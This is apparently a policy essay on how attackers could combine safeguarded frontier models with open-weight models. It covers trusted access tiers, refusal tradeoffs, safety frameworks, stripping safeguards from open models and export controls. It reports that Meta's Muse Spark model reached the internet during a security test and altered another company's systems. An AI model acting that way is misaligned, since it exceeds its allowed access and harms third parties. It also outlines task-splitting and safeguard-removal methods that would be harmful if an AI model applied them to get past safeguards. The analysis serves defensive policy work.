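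Companies mostly use these checks to decide who gets riskier help. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, in February 2026 and later added more tiers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* explains that individuals can verify their identity, businesses can apply for a whole team, and members can reach higher tiers by giving more proof that they are defenders. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

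Individual applicants to OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme undergo a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that since September 1 they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. A stolen password alone is therefore not enough to use a member's account. Members without a passkey return to standard access. According to SecurityBrief US, the programme covers defensive work such as analysing malware and testing repairs, and OpenAI is tightening restrictions on high-risk organisations and countries.

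OpenAI gave a much smaller group access to the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies from the trusted access programme, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether OpenAI chose well.

Anthropic runs the three-tier programme for security teams described in the fourth section, and a separate one for life scientists. When it planned tiered access in 2024, it intended to judge applicants on how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their proposed use was. The second test is more useful against combinations, because a company that knows what a customer is working on can notice requests that don't fit that work.

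Tiered access does little against an attacker who needs only an ordinary program from the frontier model. To cover that case, a company would have to verify everyone who uses its model for programming. That would exclude some honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, and the company would hold a large store of identity records that thieves would want. Verification also can't rule out a dishonest employee at an approved firm.

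### Warnings between companies

An attacker can split a task among several companies, much as a buyer can split a DNA order among suppliers, which leaves each company with only part of the evidence.

Suppose again that one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and that a company notices a pattern ten times as common among attackers as among honest users. The chance that a user who shows the pattern is an attacker is still only about one in 1,000, which would hardly justify closing the account. If three companies each have independent evidence of that strength about the same person, the combined evidence raises the chance to about one in 11, which would justify a careful look.

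Companies already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was developing a process for quickly sharing threat intelligence with partners. It also publishes reports on misuse, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) drew on the latest of these for new rules and examples on influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

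A public report helps other companies recognise a method, but it may arrive months later, and attackers can read it too. To connect the pieces of one attack, companies would need to compare details about particular customers within hours or days. That would expose honest customers' private information to competitors, and a mistaken warning could cut someone off from every major model at once. Companies could reduce the harm by treating a warning as a reason to investigate rather than proof, and by letting customers appeal.

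Sharing adds nothing if each company has seen only ordinary programming requests, which are equally common among attackers and honest users.

### Refusing more ordinary requests

A developer can also make its model refuse requests that merely resemble pieces of an attack. The biology test suggests that the model would have to refuse most of these requests for this to work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 42% of the smaller questions that the open model sent it, yet the two models together got more than 40% of the dangerous questions right, compared with about 30% for the open model alone.

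Suppose a company receives ten million programming requests a day, 1,000 of them from attackers, and can't tell the two kinds apart. If it refuses a tenth of all requests at random, it turns away about a million honest requests to block 100 harmful ones. If each refusal is independent, an attacker who asks three times gets at least one answer 99.9% of the time. A good classifier would do better than random refusal, but only if the attacker's requests differ from everyone else's.

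Refusals hurt honest users more when a model is doing long jobs, because a task that stops after several hours wastes far more of a programmer's time than a refused question. *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities* warns that the extra checks on Astra may pause or stop some long-running tasks in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Some users whose work is interrupted will switch to an open model, where no company monitors what they do.

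Broad refusals make most sense for tasks that few honest people need and that open models can't yet do. A company can exempt the few who do need them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes this approach to chemical and biological weapons, combining classifiers for the public with exemptions for trusted users. Ordinary programming is the opposite case, because very many people need it and open models are already good at much of it.

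### Do safety frameworks count combinations?

The leading companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what safeguards those abilities require. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic.

The policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that people using their products will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this covers combinations of models, because it concerns what users can achieve and not only what one model outputs. If an attacker succeeds by combining Claude with an open model, using Claude has made them more likely to cause harm. But the policy has Anthropic assess its own models and does not require testing them together with others. Two teams could both follow it and reach very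 different conclusions, depending on whether they assumed the attacker also had an open model.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets the High and Critical levels of ability. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this second framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The release of a much better open model is an obvious condition to include. OpenAI uses market analyses and outside research in its assessments, so it could track such releases without changing the framework.

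OpenAI and Anthropic both use a fixed baseline for some biological risks. OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents what GovAI called the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks harmless compared with the one before.

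But a fixed baseline doesn't by itself show what an attacker could do by combining models. A developer may test its model without safeguards and correctly rate it as dangerous, but can still make the mistake of then testing the safeguards against an attacker who has no open model. The developer needs to keep the old baseline for comparison but give the attacker today's open models.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to describing the problem. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, lists interactions with other AI models among the possible sources of systemic risk. This gives developers a reason to consider combinations, but it doesn't specifically instruct them to test a safeguarded model alongside the best open one.

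Such a test would be fairly easy to run. A developer could choose several open models with their refusals removed and measure how often each completes a set of dangerous tasks, first alone and then while able to query the frontier model with its normal safeguards on. The developer would have to repeat the test whenever a much better open model appeared. The hardest part would probably be finding suitable tasks, as it was for Brown and colleagues.

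### May a developer relax because a rival has?

Some frameworks also let a developer respond to what its competitors do. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at "a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

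GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research.

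The current policy still restricts how Anthropic can use this argument. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry high but wants to proceed partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits of proceeding and its efforts to get governments to act. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide, but when the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Anthropic has also promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now, whatever its competitors do. None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about hacking, the field in which open models have caught up fastest.

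Anthropic promises to delay its most capable models when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when all its competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't yet matched. Neither condition applies when a competitor with weak safeguards is only a few months behind. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but has not committed to it.

Google DeepMind also wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The EU Code excuses developers from some duties, such as outside evaluation, if a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. Under OpenAI's clause, by contrast, an unsafe model justifies less work.

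The case for considering what rivals offer is strongest when an open model is a true substitute. If anyone can download a model that does the whole harmful task, refusing the same task protects almost nobody and still inconveniences honest users. An absolute rule that ignores rivals might also push careful companies out of the market and leave customers with careless ones.

The objection is that companies can then use each release to justify the next. Suppose two companies each accept any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.05 over what is already available. After ten releases, the chance could have risen by 0.5 without either company breaking its rule, because each compared its new model with the other's last one. OpenAI's requirement that it remain more protective than its rival slows this process but doesn't stop it, because a company can lower its standards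 as its rival's fall and still be slightly safer.

In the worked example, when the open model was good only at the harmful part, the attacker's chance of success was 0.08 without access to the frontier model, 0.72 with access, and 0.81 if the frontier model never refused. The large effect of access is a reason to restrict the model more tightly, even though refusals made little difference. A clause based only on the effect of refusals would have the developer relax its safeguards when it should be considering gated release.

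OpenAI's third condition could prevent this mistake if the company included combinations of models when measuring overall risk. Anthropic's comparison of competitors could do the same if it covered what their models make possible when used with Claude, as well as whether they are equally capable.

Companies can also pause releases without waiting for their rivals. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause prevents attackers from combining a new, stronger frontier model with open models. But the risk from models already on sale can still grow, because the open models that attackers can combine with them continue to improve.

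## Would restricting open models as well solve the problem?

A government could try to restrict open models too, since attackers may get the harmful part of a task from them. In the second section's worked example, attackers succeeded with probability 0.72 by combining a safeguarded frontier model with an open model that was good only at the harmful part. If a government had stopped all new open models at that point, attackers would never have got one that could do the hard part and substitute for the frontier model. But they would have kept the open model they already had as a complement, and their chance of success with both models would have stayed at 0.72.

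A freeze on new open models would still limit misuse that combines open and frontier models on some tasks. The smaller Llama 2 models could rarely alter a good program without breaking it, and today's open models may have the same trouble with the longer programs that future frontier models write. For easier tasks, a freeze would come too late because capable open models are already available.

### Why weaker models are harder to restrict

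In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI published that August, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop distributing it but could do nothing about existing copies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that nobody can make sure all copies of an open model receive safety updates.

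A law would also need to define which models it restricts. A control on frontier models can name particular products, as the directive of June 2026 did with two of Anthropic's models, but a control on complements would have to extend to models as weak as Llama 2 70B, which Meta published in 2023. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reported in *Beyond the Binary* that the download site Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models, and that some of the ten most popular were about 400 times as large as others. Size is a rough guide to ability, but a size limit low enough to cover every useful complement would also cover a large share of the models that programmers and researchers use every day.

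Restricting open models would work only if other countries adopted the same restriction. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Meta publishes open models in the United States, and Mistral publishes them in France. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. An attacker needs only one suitable model, so the least cautious developer largely determines what attackers can get.

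### Can developers make open models safe to publish?

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Users can remove a model's refusals to get at knowledge it has learned, but this doesn't work if the model never learned it. Casper and colleagues report that filtering greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics relevant to biological weapons. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team found its version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results, but developers publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

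Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole scientific field. It works poorly for niche topics and for general tendencies, such as complying with harmful requests. That limits its value when someone combines an open model with a frontier model, because the open model may need only compliance and ordinary skill to do its part. A model that can edit a program can add a flaw to it, and a developer can't filter out programming without making the model useless to programmers. Filtering could do more in biology, where an open model without the relevant knowledge would write worse prompts for the frontier model and make less use of the replies. But those replies might supply some of the knowledge the filter removed.

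Developers can also try to make safeguards harder to remove. Casper and colleagues accept that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removal slow and expensive. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that careful selection of training data makes a model about ten times as resistant, but he thought current techniques could withstand a couple of hundred steps of hostile training at best, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. Critics say such techniques damage useful abilities or are easy to get around, though Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, think it is far too early to dismiss them.

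Even if removing a model's safeguards takes a lot of resources, someone only has to do it once. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had modified specifically to lack safeguards, so an attacker who can't train models can download one that someone else has modified. If 1,000 people independently try to strip a model's safeguards and each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But making safeguards harder to remove would still give defenders time if it delayed the first stripped copy by some months.

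### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI delayed the release of gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its researchers trained the model to perform malicious tasks, to find out what an attacker could make it do. According to Petropoulos and colleagues, the company released the model after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing open or closed models. OpenAI thus judged the model by its marginal risk.

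*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. Two leading open models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well.

The comparison with the closed model is weak evidence that publishing gpt-oss was safe. OpenAI controlled the closed model's safeguards, but anyone could remove those of gpt-oss, so an open model that is only as capable as a well-guarded closed one could still add a lot of risk. The comparison with R1 and Kimi K2 is much better evidence, because attackers could already download both. However, the best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may have had little room to show differences between strong models.

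Neither comparison covers an attacker who uses gpt-oss together with a closed model. Comparing models one at a time can miss a large effect, as another example with invented numbers shows. An old open model does the hard part of a task with probability 0.6 and the harmful part with probability 0.3. A new open model does the hard part with probability 0.3 and the harmful part with probability 0.6. The frontier model does the hard part with probability 0.9 and refuses the harmful part.

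| Models the attacker uses | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Old open model alone | 0.18 |
| New open model alone | 0.18 |
| Frontier model and old open model | 0.27 |
| Frontier model and new open model | 0.54 |
| Both open models | 0.36 |

Releasing the new model would double an attacker's chance of success, whether the attacker had access to the frontier model or only to open models. But a developer who tested the new model only by itself would find that it added nothing.

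The real effect of gpt-oss was probably smaller. Attackers already had open models, such as the Llama and Mistral models in the 2024 tests, that could do easy harmful work. For harder tasks, similar scores on a biology test don't show whether gpt-oss was more useful than other open models when combined with a frontier model. To find out, OpenAI would have had to give each open model access to the same safeguarded frontier model and compare the results.

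Petropoulos and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model against a shifting baseline and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Developers of closed models can also use one another's releases to justify their own, but they can withdraw a product that proves unsafe. Open models can't be withdrawn, so a mistaken release stays in the baseline permanently.

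### Should governments review open models before release?

Little is public about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review for AI models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently excludes open models and argues that it should include them. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark, whose closed version 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing that version less rigorously when anyone will be able to download it.

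Reviewers can remove an open model's safeguards themselves and test what remains. This addresses the usual objection that reviewing those safeguards is pointless when users can sometimes remove them in minutes. Casper and colleagues list this kind of test among the methods that need more research. Reviewers could also let the stripped model query a frontier model, to see how useful the two are together. MacCarthy answers the objection differently, arguing that people can also defeat closed models' safeguards through distillation or further training. That answer is weak, because distilling a model takes far more work than modifying a file.

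The Combating Terrorism Center commentary questions whether developers should release models that have dangerous abilities and weak guardrails. Reviewers of an open model should assume from the start that someone will remove its guardrails.

A review reduces misuse only if a bad result changes what the developer does. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release, in which a developer opens a model only after credible evidence that the risks are manageable. A developer could also run a model on its own servers first, watch how people use it, and publish the weights later. Z.ai did this briefly with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for two weeks. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice advises developers of both open and closed general-purpose models to take safety measures before release. For open models, it relies on those measures and on warnings to later users, since developers can hardly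 monitor misuse after release.

### What could hosting companies block?

Most people get an open model from a download site such as Hugging Face or use it through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. MacCarthy argues that a US ban on models that fail a safety review could cover all of these providers. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. A ban would keep a forbidden model from most businesses and casual users, but a determined attacker could still get a copy from abroad.

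Cloud companies might do more good by supervising open models than by refusing to run them. They can check customers and filter requests, as a frontier company does. If a government bans hosting, users who don't give up will move to private computers or foreign services where nobody monitors them. Suppose a careful host would stop 30 of every 100 attackers using an open model on its servers. A ban would stop more attackers only if over 30 of the 100 gave up, and it would also take the model from every honest customer.

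Moving to private hardware can leave attackers short of computing power. The operator in Taiwan described in the third section, for example, had too little to run stripped models well. This is much less of a problem with smaller models, some of which can run on a personal device. A ban on hosting would therefore hinder an attacker who needs a large open model as a substitute more than one who needs a small model as a complement.

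### Limits on chips and rented computing

Governments can also try to slow the training of new open models by controlling the chips it requires. Khawam concludes that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, which favours this approach because large numbers of advanced chips are much easier to track than copied files. Controlling the weights themselves would be harder. An article in Just Security argued that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers were, which would destroy the open access that defines these models, and would do little about misuse at home. A US rule of January 2025 required licences to export some closed models' weights but exempted published weights. The next administration soon abandoned the rule.

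Analysts disagree about how much chip controls achieve. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-designed controls delay China's ability to train frontier models and raise its costs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power but did not stop DeepSeek from developing highly competitive open models. Developers can partly make up for scarce chips with more efficient methods. A Just Security article concludes that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI when innovation spreads through open models.

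A developer that can't import advanced chips may still be able to rent them in another country's data centres. A US rule of November 19, 2026 deals with this kind of remote computing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to rented chips made a Chinese developer publish a major open model once a year instead of every six months. Assuming regular releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each release was as close to the frontier as before, those three extra months would be a useful addition to a lag of four to seven months. But another developer with more chips could release a model in between, and the first developer might keep some of its access.

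Computing limits do much less about open models that attackers combine with a frontier model, because attackers can already run many of them on ordinary machines. A rule that slowed Chinese training would keep the frontier model's help valuable to attackers for longer, and they would still have the open models to combine with it.

### The American dispute over Chinese open models

Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that Kimi K3's release in July 2026 compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. Within days, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. By September, according to Lawfare, the debate included making companies liable for hosting such models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table".

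Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. The letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models increase competition, lower prices and let customers control their own data without depending on one supplier. The signatories also judge American leadership by how widely AI spreads through the economy rather than by a single frontier model (Microsoft, 2026). They concede that open models carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of published weights. They also have money at stake. Microsoft hosts open models, Meta publishes them, and Nvidia sells chips to people who run them.

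Anthropic has the opposite commercial interest because it competes with open models, and some people accused it of wanting to ban them. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), replied that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than American ones, whether or not they publish the weights. His approval of harmless open models doesn't settle how policy should treat combinations of models, because a model that is harmless alone may become dangerous when an attacker also uses a frontier model.

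Some benefits are specific to open weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier model more freely than they could through a company's servers. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else. Armed forces can run one on a secure network and choose among suppliers. Defenders whom Anthropic or OpenAI will not approve for gated access can use open models to look for flaws in their own software. The economic benefit is harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models themselves and relied on related evidence, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run.

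A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models would lose many of these benefits and do little against misuse, because the people most likely to obey it are honest users. It might make more sense as a response to distillation or to worries about Chinese influence, which are separate problems. MacCarthy opposes banning open models as a class but would ban any that failed a safety review. He would also make access to the American market depend on complying with safety rules, partly to give China a reason to cooperate on dangerous models. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

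Others want the United States to publish better open models. Hedlin would make safer American models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security threats, including distillation. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Publishing these models could give honest users a safer choice, but attackers could still download the Chinese ones. It could even give attackers a better model to use alongside the Chinese ones if the evaluators tested each American model only by itself.

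China could stop its developers from publishing new weights, which an American ban can't do. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. In October, Beijing announced draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* interprets as a possible shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. If China did stop its companies from publishing their best models, open models might fall further behind the frontier, but GLM-5.3 and its predecessors would still be on thousands of computers.

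### What role might open models play in a first terrorist attack?

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, tries to identify in advance which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a disaster. Casper and his co-authors end with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. They count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does at least $1 billion of damage.

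Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed frontier model or an open one. This forecast is plausible but fairly broad, since it mainly excludes closed models with good safeguards. It also doesn't clearly show whether to restrict open models first, because the remedy for an attack through a poorly safeguarded closed model would be better safeguards at that company.

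An attack that combined an open model with a well-guarded frontier model could still fit the forecast. If investigators recovered only the open model from the attacker's computer, they might blame it for the whole attack.
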